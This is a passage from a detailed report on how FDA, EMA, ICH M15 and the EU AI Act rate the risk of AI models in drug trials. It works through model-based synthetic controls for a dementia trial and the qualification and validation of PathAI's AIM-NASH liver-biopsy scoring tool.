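The sponsor has to show that the model's average error, or bias, is close to zero. With 176 participants, the bias must be less than about 0.2 points to keep the chance of a false positive below 5 percent. To estimate the bias with a 95 percent confidence interval of ±0.2 points, the sponsor would have to test the model on about 7,200 patients who did not receive the drug and who resemble the new trial's participants.

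### Where the bias comes from

*Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* sets out three conditions for a valid estimate. The treatments must be well defined, with no participant's treatment affecting another's outcome. The external data must include patients like those in the trial. And the researchers must have measured every characteristic that both affects the outcome and differs between the trial and the external data. This last condition holds by design in a randomised trial, but the sponsor of a single-arm trial has to assume it. The paper acknowledges that it may be the strongest assumption of the three.

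In the dementia trial, for example, people who volunteer may have more help at home than the historical patients did. If help at home slows the decline and no one recorded it, the model will predict too much worsening. Participants also know they are receiving the new drug, and their hopes may improve their scores for a while. Patients in an observational study would not show this placebo effect.

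A change in diagnosis can have the same result. FDA's *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) describes a genetic disorder that doctors used to diagnose from its symptoms but now detect earlier with a genetic test. Even if the drug did nothing, patients in a new trial would live longer after diagnosis than the historical patients because they were diagnosed earlier.

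Statisticians can reduce some of these errors. In a "doubly robust" analysis, they also run the model on historical controls, giving more weight to those who resemble the trial's participants. If the model predicts 1.5 points too much worsening for these controls as well, the statisticians subtract that error from the estimated effect. The analysis gives the right answer in large samples if either the model or the weighting is correct.

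Using historical controls for the correction brings back some of the random variation, and the correction becomes less effective when those controls differ from the participants. When the Unlearn researchers reanalysed trials in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and Huntington's disease, they estimated that the historical controls provided only as much information as a well-matched group about 20 to 60 percent of their size, depending on the endpoint.

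The correction can find only errors that also occur in the historical data. If the model is accurate for past patients but today's participants have more help at home, the statisticians will find no error in the historical controls to subtract. A doubly robust analysis guards against choosing the wrong formula for the measured characteristics, but not against missing important characteristics that nobody measured.

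FDA's guidance on external controls, which the agency still lists as a draft, is cautious for this reason. It states that in many situations an external control is unlikely to credibly demonstrate a drug's effectiveness, and that sponsors should then choose another design. It also states that unmeasured differences and the lack of blinding "cannot be eliminated". The guidance focuses on comparisons with individual patients' records, but the Unlearn researchers accept that its considerations also apply to digital twins.

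FDA does not rule out such trials, but it considers them more convincing when the expected effect is large and the course of the disease is well understood. For example, cancer trials often measure how many tumours shrink, because tumours rarely shrink without treatment. A bias of 1.5 points would matter little if the dementia drug improved the outcome by 15 points, but the sponsor hopes for an improvement of only 3.

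A model has some advantages over a direct comparison with historical patients. Developers can train it on records that are too incomplete or varied for direct matching, and they can check its predictions against known outcomes before the trial starts. They can also lock the model in advance, which prevents anyone from choosing a flattering control group after seeing the results. Unlearn's *Not every use of AI in trial analysis carries the same risk* (2026) promotes these advantages but concedes that model-based controls offer "no guarantee of unbiased estimation". The concession carries some weight because a seller has little reason to exaggerate that problem.

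If the trial is pivotal, influence and consequence are both high, and so is the model risk. But most single-arm trials are not pivotal. If the sponsor uses the result only to decide whether to run a randomised trial next, the main harm from a false positive is a wasted trial, which costs money and burdens participants. The consequence is then lower, although the bias is just as large.

### Whether influence captures the difference

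The three ratings come out in a sensible order, as the table shows for a pivotal trial.

| | Adjusting a trial of fixed size | Planning a smaller trial | Replacing the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Does the drug work? | How many people does the trial need? | Does the drug work? |
| Role of the model | Make the estimate more precise | Supply the expected gain in precision | Supply the outcomes of the missing control group |
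| Other evidence | Two randomised groups | Earlier trials and a cautious margin | Outcomes of treated participants only |
| Influence | Low | Medium to high, depending on the cut | High |
| Consequence | High | Low to medium | High |
| Likely rating | Medium on the matrix, low in practice | Medium | High |
| Main damage from a poor model | Little or no gain in precision | A real effect is easier to miss | A useless drug can appear effective |

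The model is used to answer the same question in the first and last columns, so under FDA's rules the two uses have the same consequence. Any difference in their risk must come from the model's influence. The matrix places them only one step apart, at medium and high, even though a prediction error of 1.5 points has no effect on the false positive rate in one and raises it to 63 percent in the other.

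FDA defines a model's influence as how much it contributes relative to the other evidence. This can be a poor guide to what happens when the model is wrong. Suppose a developer produced a score that had an unusually high correlation of 0.9 with the outcome. Adjusting for it in a randomised trial would reduce the variance by 81 percent, which is like having five times as many participants. An assessor could reasonably call the model's influence high, but a constant error in its predictions would still cancel out, and the type I error would stay at 2.5 percent.

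A second trial might randomise 176 people to the drug and 88 to the control treatment. To make up for the small control group, the sponsor gives half the weight to the actual controls and half to the model's predictions, this time with a correlation of 0.5. Half of a 1.5-point error in the predictions would remain in the estimated effect, and the chance of a false positive would be about 15 percent. This use is more dangerous than the previous one, even though the model appears to have less influence, which looks medium because the actual controls get equal weight.

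These cases differ in whether an error in the model can bias the result. That depends on how the statisticians use the predictions, and a reviewer can often work it out from the formula before anyone has tested the model. In the randomised analysis, the errors affect both groups and cancel. In the single-arm trial they don't cancel, and in the mixed design they cancel only in part.

FDA's definition of influence can reasonably be defended. An assessor who considers the "other evidence" carefully could rate the influence as low even for the extraordinary score, because a randomised control group allows the treatment effect to be estimated without the model. The definition also has to cover uses that involve no estimate of a treatment effect, such as deciding which participants can leave the hospital. And bias isn't the only danger, because a trial that is too small can mislead its sponsor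 even if it is unbiased.

The model's influence would be easier to judge if the sponsor rated it separately for each kind of wrong decision. When the model is used in the analysis of a randomised trial, it has almost no influence on whether a useless drug appears effective, but some influence on whether the trial detects a useful one. When it replaces the control group, it has a large influence on both.

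A sponsor could also add one sentence to the context of use, stating how the estimated effect would change if every prediction were wrong by the same amount. For the dementia drug, an error of 1.5 points would not change the estimate in the randomised trial, but would change it by 0.75 points in the mixed design and 1.5 points in the single-arm trial. A reviewer could compare these figures with the 3-point benefit the sponsor hopes to find.

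## An AI tool for reading liver biopsies, qualified for one use

An AI model can help measure an outcome as well as predict one. PathAI's AIM-NASH tool scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH). In this disease, fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring, which can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer or death. The disease used to be called NASH, and PathAI now calls the tool AIM-MASH.

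EMA qualified AIM-NASH in February 2025, and FDA followed in December. EMA described its opinion as its first on an AI-based method, although PROCOVA, which it qualified in 2022, can also use machine learning.

### Why the endpoint is hard to measure

A pathologist scores four features of each biopsy, using definitions that appear in the tool's user manual, PathAI's *AIM-NASH Algorithm for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-Alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2023). Steatosis (fat) and lobular inflammation each get 0 to 3 points, and ballooning (swollen, damaged liver cells) gets 0 to 2. The sum of these three is the activity score. The fourth feature, fibrosis, is staged separately from 0 (no scarring) to 4 (cirrhosis). Some definitions leave a lot to the pathologist's judgment, such as those for ballooning, where "few" ballooned cells score 1 and "many" score 2.

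MASH trials mostly enrol people with an activity score of at least 4 and a fibrosis stage of 2 or more. In a phase 3 trial of the drug resmetirom, one of the two main endpoints was an improvement of at least one fibrosis stage without a worse activity score. When a reader is unsure between two neighbouring stages, the choice can therefore determine whether a participant counts as a success.

Pathologists often score the same biopsy differently. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) cites a study of 678 biopsies in which pathologists agreed on the fibrosis stage only 51 percent of the time and on the activity score 32 percent. When they reread the same slides, they repeated their own fibrosis stage 72 percent of the time and their own inflammation score 55 percent. EMA considered this study close to a worst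 case, but other studies also found poor to moderate agreement on inflammation and ballooning.

Disagreement of this kind can hide a drug's effect. Suppose fibrosis truly improves in 20 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the treated group. Suppose also that the readers recognise 75 percent of the real improvements and report an improvement in 15 percent of the participants who had none. They would then report improvement in 27 percent of the control group and 39 percent of the treated group, so the difference would shrink from 20 percentage points to 12. For 90 percent power, the sponsor would need about 320 people per group instead of about 105.

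Sponsors commonly have two pathologists read each biopsy and a third settle disagreements. This takes time, and PathAI wants to replace the panel with one pathologist who uses AIM-NASH.

### From slide to score

The tool needs two digital images of each biopsy. One shows a slide with a general tissue stain, for the three activity features, and the other shows a slide with a stain that brings out scar tissue. One set of neural networks labels the features in each image pixel by pixel, and a second set turns the pattern of labels into scores. The developers trained the first set on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists, and the second on scores from 10 pathologists. The second set also learned how much each of the 10 tended to score high or low, and it leaves out these biases when scoring new slides.

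AIM-NASH outputs four whole-number scores and coloured overlays that mark where it found each feature. The pathologist checks the quality of the tissue and the images, looks for signs of other diseases, and then accepts or rejects each score.

A pathologist who disagrees with the tool's score by one point is expected to accept it. If the difference is two points or more, a second pathologist reviews that feature. If the second pathologist agrees with the first, their score is final. If not, they discuss the case, and the first pathologist's score stands if they still can't agree.

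This rule gives the tool more influence than the word "aid" suggests. In the main validation study, pathologists differed from AIM-NASH by one point in 15 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in only 0.3 to 1.8 percent. A one-point difference is enough to decide whether a participant's fibrosis has improved. The rule is still reasonable, because if every pathologist could move a score by one point, much of the disagreement that the tool is meant to remove would come back.

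### What EMA and FDA accepted

EMA's human medicines committee adopted its opinion on 27 February 2025. FDA announced its qualification on 8 December. The table compares the opinion with the announcement.

| | EMA | FDA (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | MASH | MASH |
| Type of trial | Phase 2 and 3, for enrolment and for primary or secondary outcomes based on biopsies | Clinical trials, no phase stated |
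| Final reading | A single central pathologist, who accepts or rejects each score | Pathologists, who are "fully responsible for final interpretation" |
| Model version | The locked version, with no major changes | Not stated |
| Scanner | Aperio AT2 | Not stated |
| Exclusion | Progression to cirrhosis as a trial's final endpoint | None stated |

FDA's announcement is a few paragraphs long and EMA's opinion runs to 71 pages, so the gaps in the right-hand column don't mean that FDA accepts any scanner or any version. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* describes FDA's accepted use as enrolment and endpoints in phase 2 and 3 trials, for accelerated approval. Accelerated approval lets a sponsor sell a drug based on an early measure, such as a biopsy, before showing that patients stay healthier for longer.

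EMA's one exclusion from the accepted use was the final endpoint in trials that enrol people without cirrhosis, which can include whether they go on to develop it. AIM-NASH distinguished cirrhosis from earlier stages about as well as individual pathologists did, but PathAI had not designed its studies to confirm this. EMA explains the exclusion only in its discussion of the results. The context of use itself refers to primary or secondary outcomes based on biopsies, so a sponsor that read only that statement could think that cirrhosis was covered.

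The accepted use is also more exact than PathAI's first proposal. In the title of its 2020 *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* to FDA, PathAI called the tool's scores a "surrogate endpoint", a measure that stands in for how patients feel or how long they live. It later proposed to EMA "an adjunctive tool that aids the pathologist". The final wording specifies the number of pathologists, what they do with each score and which scanner the laboratory uses, so a reviewer can check a trial against those details.

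### What the validation studies showed

PathAI's main study used 1,501 biopsy samples from three completed trials. It followed the full procedure, with six pathologists reviewing the tool's scores. Eight other pathologists scored the samples without AI, with at least three scoring each sample. The reference standard was the consensus of two expert pathologists, with a third to break ties.

Weighted kappa measured agreement with the consensus, giving partial credit for near misses. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. PathAI had to show that pathologists using the tool scored no more than 0.1 lower than individual pathologists did.

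| Feature | Individual pathologists | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

These results support using the tool to assist a single pathologist. Agreement was clearly better for inflammation and ballooning, the features on which pathologists differ most, and no worse for steatosis and fibrosis. For fibrosis, often the most important endpoint, the gain in accuracy was close to zero.

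The last two columns are almost identical, so the pathologists' review added very little to average accuracy. This is expected, because they can only reject a score that is at least two points off.

"Better" here means closer to a consensus of pathologists whom PathAI chose, partly for their earlier work for the company. The study can't show that the tool assesses the liver more accurately than they do. EMA pointed out that the tool would replace a panel in real trials, so comparing it with individual pathologists was not the most relevant test. PathAI then compared it with a second consensus, made from the scores of the pathologists who worked without AI. The tool did slightly worse than that consensus but stayed within the margin of 0.1. PathAI (2025) advertises it as "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists", which is a generous reading of this result.

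An earlier study tested the software without a pathologist on 607 samples. The software again met the margin for all four features. The study also used about 145 of the samples to test consistency. When a laboratory scanned the same slide on three different days, the tool gave the same score 93 to 96 percent of the time. With three scanners at different sites, the figure was 85 to 91 percent. PathAI had aimed to show more than 85 percent agreement, but across sites it could do so only for ballooning. The tool was still much more consistent than the pathologists, who agreed with one another 45 to 70 percent of the time.

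The algorithm is "100% repeatable", as PathAI's announcement puts it, only when it runs again on the same image. A biopsy scanned at two sites would get two different fibrosis stages about 13 percent of the time. PathAI argues that the same-site figures matter more, because one central laboratory usually scans all of a trial's slides. That argument is reasonable for such trials, and sponsors have a reason to use a single laboratory for scanning.

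The limit to one scanner rests on a separate study of 159 cases. Pathologists agreed with the reference diagnosis about equally often when reading images from the Aperio AT2 (74.3 percent) and when reading glass slides (74.5 percent). No comparable study covers other scanners. The software blocks images from another manufacturer's scanner, but for an unsuitable scanner type it only displays a warning and continues, so the trial's staff have to enforce this part of the context of use.

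For enrolment, the most useful result is that pathologists with the tool were better at identifying people with an activity score of at least 4 (a kappa of 0.674, against 0.577 without it). For endpoints, they were better at recognising that the disease had resolved (0.532 against 0.370). The tool did less well on mild scarring. The kappa for separating stages 0 and 1 from the rest was 0.497 with the tool and 0.539 without it, and the confidence interval extended beyond the permitted margin.

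PathAI also rescored biopsies from five completed trials using the software alone. In FALCON 1, a phase 2 trial of pegbelfermin, the response rate by the original reading was 16 percent in the placebo group and 27 to 33 percent in the three treated groups, a trend that was not significant (p = 0.148). With AIM-NASH, the rates were 19 percent and 31 to 44 percent (p = 0.013), according to PathAI (2022). In a trial of semaglutide, however, the lower doses looked less effective after rescoring, and in the phase 3 resmetirom trial the response rates fell somewhat in every group but the conclusion stayed the same. Because the changes went in both directions, EMA saw no sign of systematic bias. Five trials are a small sample, but they are better evidence on this point than any kappa because they show how rescoring changes the estimated effect of a drug.

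### The tool as an aid to one pathologist

Neither EMA's opinion nor FDA's announcement places the qualified use on a risk matrix. In a pivotal trial, the consequence of a wrong answer is high. The tool's influence also seems high rather than moderate. A pathologist signs every reading, but the tool replaces two or more independent readers, and the remaining one can't correct a one-point error. EMA accepted this use because it found the evidence strong enough, which doesn't imply that the risk is low.

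AIM-NASH receives only the images, not the treatment assignment, so if a drug does nothing to the liver, the tool's mistakes affect both groups alike and the type I error rate stays at the level the sponsor set. But the tool could bias the result if a drug changes how tissue looks without healing it. Suppose a drug clears fat but leaves the scars, and the model tends to give less fatty tissue lower fibrosis scores even if the scarring is the same. The treated group's fibrosis would then appear to improve when it had not.

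There is no evidence that AIM-NASH makes this mistake. Its agreement with the consensus was similar before and during treatment, but PathAI could check this in only two of the three trials in its main study, those of pegbelfermin and obeticholic acid. The sponsor of a drug that works differently from these could check by having a panel read a random sample of later biopsies from both groups.

Two pathologists may decide the final score for slides that the first one rejects, while AIM-NASH in effect scores the rest. EMA therefore also advises sponsors to test whether the drug's effect changes if they use the tool's scores for the rejected slides too.

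### The tool as the sole reader

Suppose a sponsor removes the pathologist and lets AIM-NASH determine the primary endpoint. The question and the consequence stay the same, but the model's influence becomes as high as it can be. Judging by the table above, average accuracy would hardly change.

The pathologist contributes most in unusual cases. PathAI listed several things that were absent from the models' development, including tissue from other organs, biopsies in many fragments, slides with very little usable tissue and unfamiliar artefacts. EMA considered these gaps fairly unimportant because a qualified pathologist always takes part. That reasoning no longer applies if nobody looks at the slides. At the rate in the validation study, a trial with 1,000 participants and two biopsies each would also produce about 37 two-point disagreements on fibrosis, and nobody would be there to raise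 them.

To justify this use, a sponsor would need to test the software mostly on such difficult slides and build in a way for it to detect when it should not give a score. The sponsor would also need another way to spot a second liver disease, such as viral hepatitis.

### The tool as a screen for eligibility

The use that EMA accepted includes enrolment, as long as a pathologist reviews the scores. Investigators use them to check whether a person has the right activity score and fibrosis stage for the trial. An error usually does less damage here than at the endpoint, because randomisation still makes the groups comparable. But it may let in people who are too healthy to benefit, or people with cirrhosis whom the drug could harm.

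The tool correctly recognised stage 2 or 3 fibrosis 9.3 percentage points more often than individual pathologists did, but correctly ruled it out 8.6 points less often. If a trial screened 1,000 people, 400 of whom had stage 2 or 3 fibrosis, the tool would at those rates find about 37 more eligible people and let in about 52 more ineligible ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the drug's side effects and on how hard it is to find participants.

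Letting the software reject people before any pathologist sees their slides would be outside the accepted use. The evidence for a sponsor doing this is limited because most of the validation samples came from people who had already qualified for a trial. Fewer than 1 percent of the samples had no fibrosis. EMA remarked that more samples from people who failed screening could have helped.

### The tool as a diagnostic in ordinary care

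Doctors in a hospital would use the score to decide whether a patient has MASH and needs treatment, so a wrong score may lead to the wrong treatment or none. In a trial, some reading errors average out over hundreds of participants, and researchers can compare the result with a control group.

PathAI states that the tool is not for use in diagnostic procedures, but the headline of EMA's news item describes it as a tool "to diagnose inflammatory liver disease".

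Most of the missing evidence concerns patients. Hospitals see more people with mild disease or other liver conditions than MASH trials do, and the validation samples represent those people worst. Hospitals also use other scanners and staining methods, and PathAI generated all its validation data in the United States. A maker would have to test the tool under those conditions and show that doctors make better decisions with it. It would also have to comply with medical device law, which the qualifications do not address.

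### What qualification settles for other sponsors

According to PathAI, other sponsors in the United States can rely on AIM-NASH within its qualified use when they apply to test or sell a drug, without resubmitting the evidence or having FDA review it again. In Europe, EMA's committee can accept the tool's results as scientifically valid, according to VPH Institute's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*.

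This saves a lot of work. PathAI first met FDA about the tool in January 2020, almost six years before the agency qualified it. Few tools reach qualification. On 1 January 2026, FDA had 63 biomarker projects in development and had qualified 11, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet.

EMA qualified the model in its locked state and has no procedure for amending a qualification. For each drug, the sponsor must therefore still document in its marketing application every change to the tool since qualification, including minor ones, and report how well the tool performed. After major changes, PathAI may have to seek qualification again. EMA also warned that a model's performance can decline over time even if nobody changes it, and said there was no established framework yet for managing this.

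FDA's programme has a similar difficulty with new uses. Pink Sheet reported that in 2026 a working group convened by the research organisation Friends of Cancer Research asked the agency for clearer ways to expand a qualified context of use. For example, a sponsor that wanted to use a different scanner would benefit from knowing which existing studies it could reuse.

Qualification doesn't show whether a particular drug works or whether a better biopsy score means a longer or healthier life. That link depends on the disease and the drug, not on how accurately anyone reads the slides.

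Qualification also doesn't make AIM-NASH the right tool for reading biopsies from a trial that has already finished. WAYFIND, a phase 2 trial in people with cirrhosis, tested semaglutide with cilofexor and firsocostat. The combination missed its fibrosis endpoint when pathologists read the biopsies but met it when they used AIM-NASH. PathAI concludes that the trial would have succeeded if the sponsor had planned to use the tool, and suggests that this could have sped up approval.

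The manual reading may have missed a real effect. But a sponsor that can choose between two readings after seeing both has two chances to succeed. If each reading has a 2.5 percent chance of making a useless drug look effective, the chance that at least one does can be almost 5 percent. The sponsor therefore has to name its reader in the protocol, before anyone has scored the biopsies, and accept that reader's result even if the other one would have been more favourable.

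## How European and international rules scope the same risk

EMA assessed PROCOVA and AIM-NASH individually. For models it has not qualified, a sponsor's main guide in Europe is EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024), which covers a medicine from discovery to the years after approval. EMA finished the paper four months before FDA published its draft, and the two documents sort uses of AI differently.

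### EMA's two labels

EMA uses two labels instead of a matrix, and a use can have one, both or neither. "High patient risk" applies to uses where an error affects someone's safety. "High regulatory impact" applies to uses with a substantial effect on a regulator's decision, and EMA's example is a model that affects the primary endpoint in a late-stage trial.

The discharge model for Drug A has high patient risk, but if the study is early and small, the model may have little effect on whether regulators later approve the drug. A program that deletes unusual values from a pivotal trial's data has low patient risk but can strongly affect approval. The regulatory impact label therefore covers the kind of risk that the Duke-Margolis Institute found missing from FDA's examples.

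EMA does not divide the labels into levels, define "substantial", or rate influence and consequence separately. It explains that regulatory impact depends on the stage of development and on how much weight the evidence will carry, so a model's influence is already part of the label.

EMA bases the risk of AI on more factors than FDA does, adding the technology and the quality of the data to the context of use and the model's influence. EMA could therefore regard a more accurate model as less risky, which FDA's rating does not allow. The model's label would probably not change, however, because EMA defines both labels by how the model is used.

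EMA originally used only the term "high risk". According to RAPS's *EMA adopts reflection paper on AI/ML*, the agency introduced the two new terms after the EU's AI Act gave "high-risk" its own legal meaning.

### What EMA asks of a model in a pivotal trial

EMA treats a model that transforms, analyses or interprets trial data as part of the statistical analysis. In a late-stage trial, the sponsor must therefore describe it in the statistical analysis plan, in which the statisticians commit to their methods in advance. The plan must specify how staff will prepare the data and include models that are either frozen and documented or qualified by EMA. A frozen model's parameters can no longer adapt to new data.

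The sponsor must freeze the models and the data preparation before it locks the trial's database and learns who received which treatment. If anyone makes an unplanned change after that, EMA considers the results post hoc and unsuitable as confirmatory evidence.

EMA's rules on continuous learning also depend on the context of use. For pivotal trials, EMA states that "incremental learning approaches are not accepted", so a model may not keep learning while the trial is running. The sponsor can change the model only after going back to the regulator to amend the analysis plan. EMA is more flexible about monitoring side effects after approval, where a model that sorts incoming reports may improve continuously.

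EMA also wants more than the usual independent test data. Before using a model in a setting with high regulatory impact, the sponsor should test it on data generated after the developers finished it. Older data can mislead in ways that are hard to detect. For example, the same patient may appear in two databases, or the developers may already know how an old trial turned out.

This would take time for the dementia drug, because each participant's outcome takes 18 months to observe. The sponsor could freeze the model before its phase 2 trial and test it on that trial's placebo group. With 100 people in the group, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.63, which is precise enough to plan a somewhat smaller phase 3 trial. But the average prediction error would be uncertain by about 1.7 points in either direction. That is too imprecise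 for a model-based control, since an error of 1.5 points was enough to make a useless drug look effective in most trials. EMA does not specify how large the test should be, so the sponsor has to work out the size from how it will use the model.

EMA prefers transparent models. A sponsor may use a "black box" if it shows that interpretable models don't perform well enough or aren't robust enough. This could be hard to show for some prognostic scores. In the Alzheimer's data that Schuler and colleagues used, a single test item predicted the outcome almost as well as their model.

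If a use has either label and EMA has not qualified the method for it, regulators may ask for the full model architecture, development logs and training data. They can do this when they assess a trial or marketing application, or during an inspection. When a sponsor buys such a model from another company, EMA expects the maker to have supplied these details through a qualification procedure for that context of use. This partly answers the question about vendors that commenters put to FDA, though it is a heavy requirement for a small software company.

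EMA considers most analyses in early trials to be lower risk. The exceptions include models that assign treatments or choose doses, and early trials that will supply much of the evidence for approval.

### ICH M15

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and industry associations agree on common technical guidelines, has a scheme much closer to FDA's. EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) is the European edition. Model-informed drug development means using modelling and simulation to generate evidence about a drug, for example to predict the effect of an untested dose.

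ICH's regulatory members adopted M15 on 29 January 2026, and it took effect in the EU on 23 July. FDA issued it in June as a final guidance, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026). FDA therefore has a final document that sets out nearly the same risk assessment as its unfinished AI guidance.

The two are similar because both borrow from V&V 40. Under M15, the sponsor fills in a table that starts with the question of interest and the context of use. The sponsor then rates four things as low, medium or high and gives reasons for each rating.

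The first two, model influence and the consequence of a wrong decision, mean nearly the same as in FDA's draft. M15 adds that influence should generally be high if the model is the only source. It is also clearer about probability. Under M15, the sponsor considers how likely a wrong decision is to cause harm, not how likely the model is to be wrong.

The third rating, model risk, combines influence and consequence. If the two differ, the risk "may be driven by the most influential of the two items", and the sponsor has to explain its choice. For the vials of Drug B, where influence is low and consequence is high, one sponsor could defend a low rating and another a high one. This approach is less consistent than a fixed matrix, but it allows a sensible rating for covariate adjustment, where FDA's matrix seems too strict.

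The fourth rating, model impact, has no counterpart in FDA's draft. It measures how far the proposed approach departs from regulatory standards, or from what regulators expect if no standard exists. This rating need not match how serious an error would be, so an unusual method can have high impact even in a minor decision. Model risk determines how thoroughly the sponsor must evaluate the model, whereas model impact is mainly a reason to talk to regulators early.

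The sponsor fills in a separate table for each question. For the dementia drug, the sponsor would need one table for whether the drug works and another for how many people the trial needs. At the planning stage, it adds the technical criteria the model must meet. After the analysis, it adds the results and a conclusion about whether they count as evidence. The details go into a model analysis plan and a model analysis report, which serve much the same purpose as FDA's credibility assessment plan and report.

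M15 lists AI and machine learning among the methods it covers, alongside older ones such as models of how a drug moves through the body. It warns of overfitting in AI models (learning details of the training data that do not hold elsewhere), but leaves the technical side of model development to other standards. It does not call for prospective test data or ban learning during a trial. It encourages testing on independent data in general and describes it as essential in some cases.

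Its scope is also narrower than that of FDA's draft in one respect, because it covers only model-informed development. A model that predicts how patients would fare on the control treatment fits that definition well. A tool that measures scarring in a biopsy image fits less well, and a program that removes duplicate records probably does not fit. The completed table in ICH's *Example of Assessment Table* (2026) does not help with such cases, because it concerns adding a fixed dose to a label that sets the dose by body weight.

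### The ten joint principles

EMA and FDA published ten joint principles on 14 January 2026 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). EMA's two-page *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) lists them. Seven of the principles cover human-centric design, adherence to standards, multidisciplinary expertise, data governance and documentation, model design, life cycle management, and clear information for users and patients.

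The other three principles concern context of use and risk. Principle 2 calls for validation, risk mitigation and oversight in proportion to "the context of use and determined model risk". Principle 4 requires a well-defined context of use, which the agencies explain as the "role and scope for why it is being used". Under principle 8, developers should use data and measures suited to the context of use to assess the complete system, including how people interact with the AI.

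These principles bring EMA's vocabulary closer to FDA's. EMA used "context of use" throughout its 2024 paper, but the glossary defined neither that term nor "model risk". Both agencies now use both terms and describe a context of use by role and scope, as V&V 40 does.

The agreement covers little more than vocabulary. The agencies do not say how to determine model risk, who determines it or what counts as proportionate. One sponsor could call a model low risk, another could call the same model high risk, and both could claim to follow principle 2. The principles are not legally binding, although the law firm Osborne Clarke expects them to shape what both agencies look for in submissions.

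### Why the EU AI Act gives a different answer

The AI Act, a law in force since 1 August 2024, applies to AI in general. The drug-industry federation EFPIA lists the Act's four risk categories as prohibited, high, limited and minimal. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list that includes employment, education and border management, or because it is, or is a safety component of, a product under certain EU safety laws. Those laws include the ones on medical devices but not those on medicines.

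Much of the AI in drug research may fall outside the Act. Article 2(6) exempts systems "specifically developed and put into service" only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems before they reach the market or enter service. According to Pinsent Masons, EFPIA argues that these provisions cover AI used solely to research and develop medicines.

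This reading is plausible for the dementia model if its developer built it only for use in trials. It is less convincing for a general language model that a sponsor licenses to sort patients' records, because nobody developed it specifically for research.

Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to Mondaq's article on AI in medical devices, *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI*. EMA notes that AI used to manage an individual patient's care may be a medical device, but it leaves that classification to others. One could therefore argue that the sponsor of Drug A is testing a device in real-world conditions when it sends participants home on a model's advice. The European Commission plans guidance on how the research exemptions apply to the development of medicines, according to Hogan Lovells.

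A model outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class can still be high risk to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The Act classifies a system by the product it belongs to or the field in which people use it, while EMA considers what depends on the output in a particular trial. For example, a model-based control does not guide patients' care and is probably not a medical device, so it is likely to be exempt from the Act as a tool used only for research. In a pivotal trial, however, it would supply half of the comparison EMA uses to decide whether the drug works.

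Conversely, a hospital's AI system for reading scans may be a high-risk device under the Act, while a sponsor uses its output only for an exploratory measure with no effect on the drug's approval.

The 2026 changes to the Act mostly concern timing. In May, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components under product laws, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, now includes the new timetable among the changes to the Act in its summary, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

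The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It interprets the test for AI in regulated products broadly, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), so more of the devices that sponsors use in trials could count as high-risk. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) explains that the Act's requirements apply to those devices in addition to device law. A sponsor would have to satisfy EMA separately.

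### Guidance still to come

The 2024 reflection paper remains EMA's main text on AI in trials, but a more detailed guideline on AI in clinical development is in preparation. It was still in the scoping and drafting phase in June 2026, according to notes EMA (2026) published from a meeting with industry. Regulators plan to consult on a concept paper first and complete the guideline in 2027. Meeting participants stressed the importance of aligning it with M15 and FDA's draft.

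Its level of detail is uncertain. At an earlier meeting, in February, industry associations asked for a framework that separates high-risk from low-risk uses, with templates and examples. According to EMA's notes, regulators replied that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context. That is a fair objection to detailed acceptance criteria but a weaker reason not to publish worked examples.

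The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (2025) would amend the EU's clinical trials regulation, among other laws. According to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting of European medicines regulators on 16 June, Article 31 would require EMA to develop guidance on AI across a medicine's life cycle, and Article 27E concerns AI in clinical trials. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the proposal at the time of the meeting. The regulators also discussed a possible ICH guideline on AI, but decided that European guidance came first.

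### The three uses under each scheme

The table below applies the schemes to the three uses of the dementia model. It assumes a pivotal trial, a moderate cut in the size of the smaller trial, and a model built only for research. The ratings are inferences from the texts, since no regulator has rated these examples. The joint principles have no row because they contain no rating scale.

| Scheme | Adjusting a trial of fixed size | Planning a smaller trial | Replacing the control group |
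|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's draft: model risk | Medium | Medium | High |
| EMA's reflection paper | High regulatory impact | High regulatory impact | High regulatory impact |
| ICH M15: model risk | Low or medium | Medium | High |
| ICH M15: model impact | Low | Medium | High |
| EU AI Act | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |

EMA gives all three uses the same label because in each, the model's scores enter the analysis of the primary endpoint. Yet in its opinion on PROCOVA, EMA treats the first use as safe even if the model is poor. A sponsor could cite that opinion to argue for lighter requirements. But EMA qualified the statistical method, not any particular model, so it could still ask for the model's development records.

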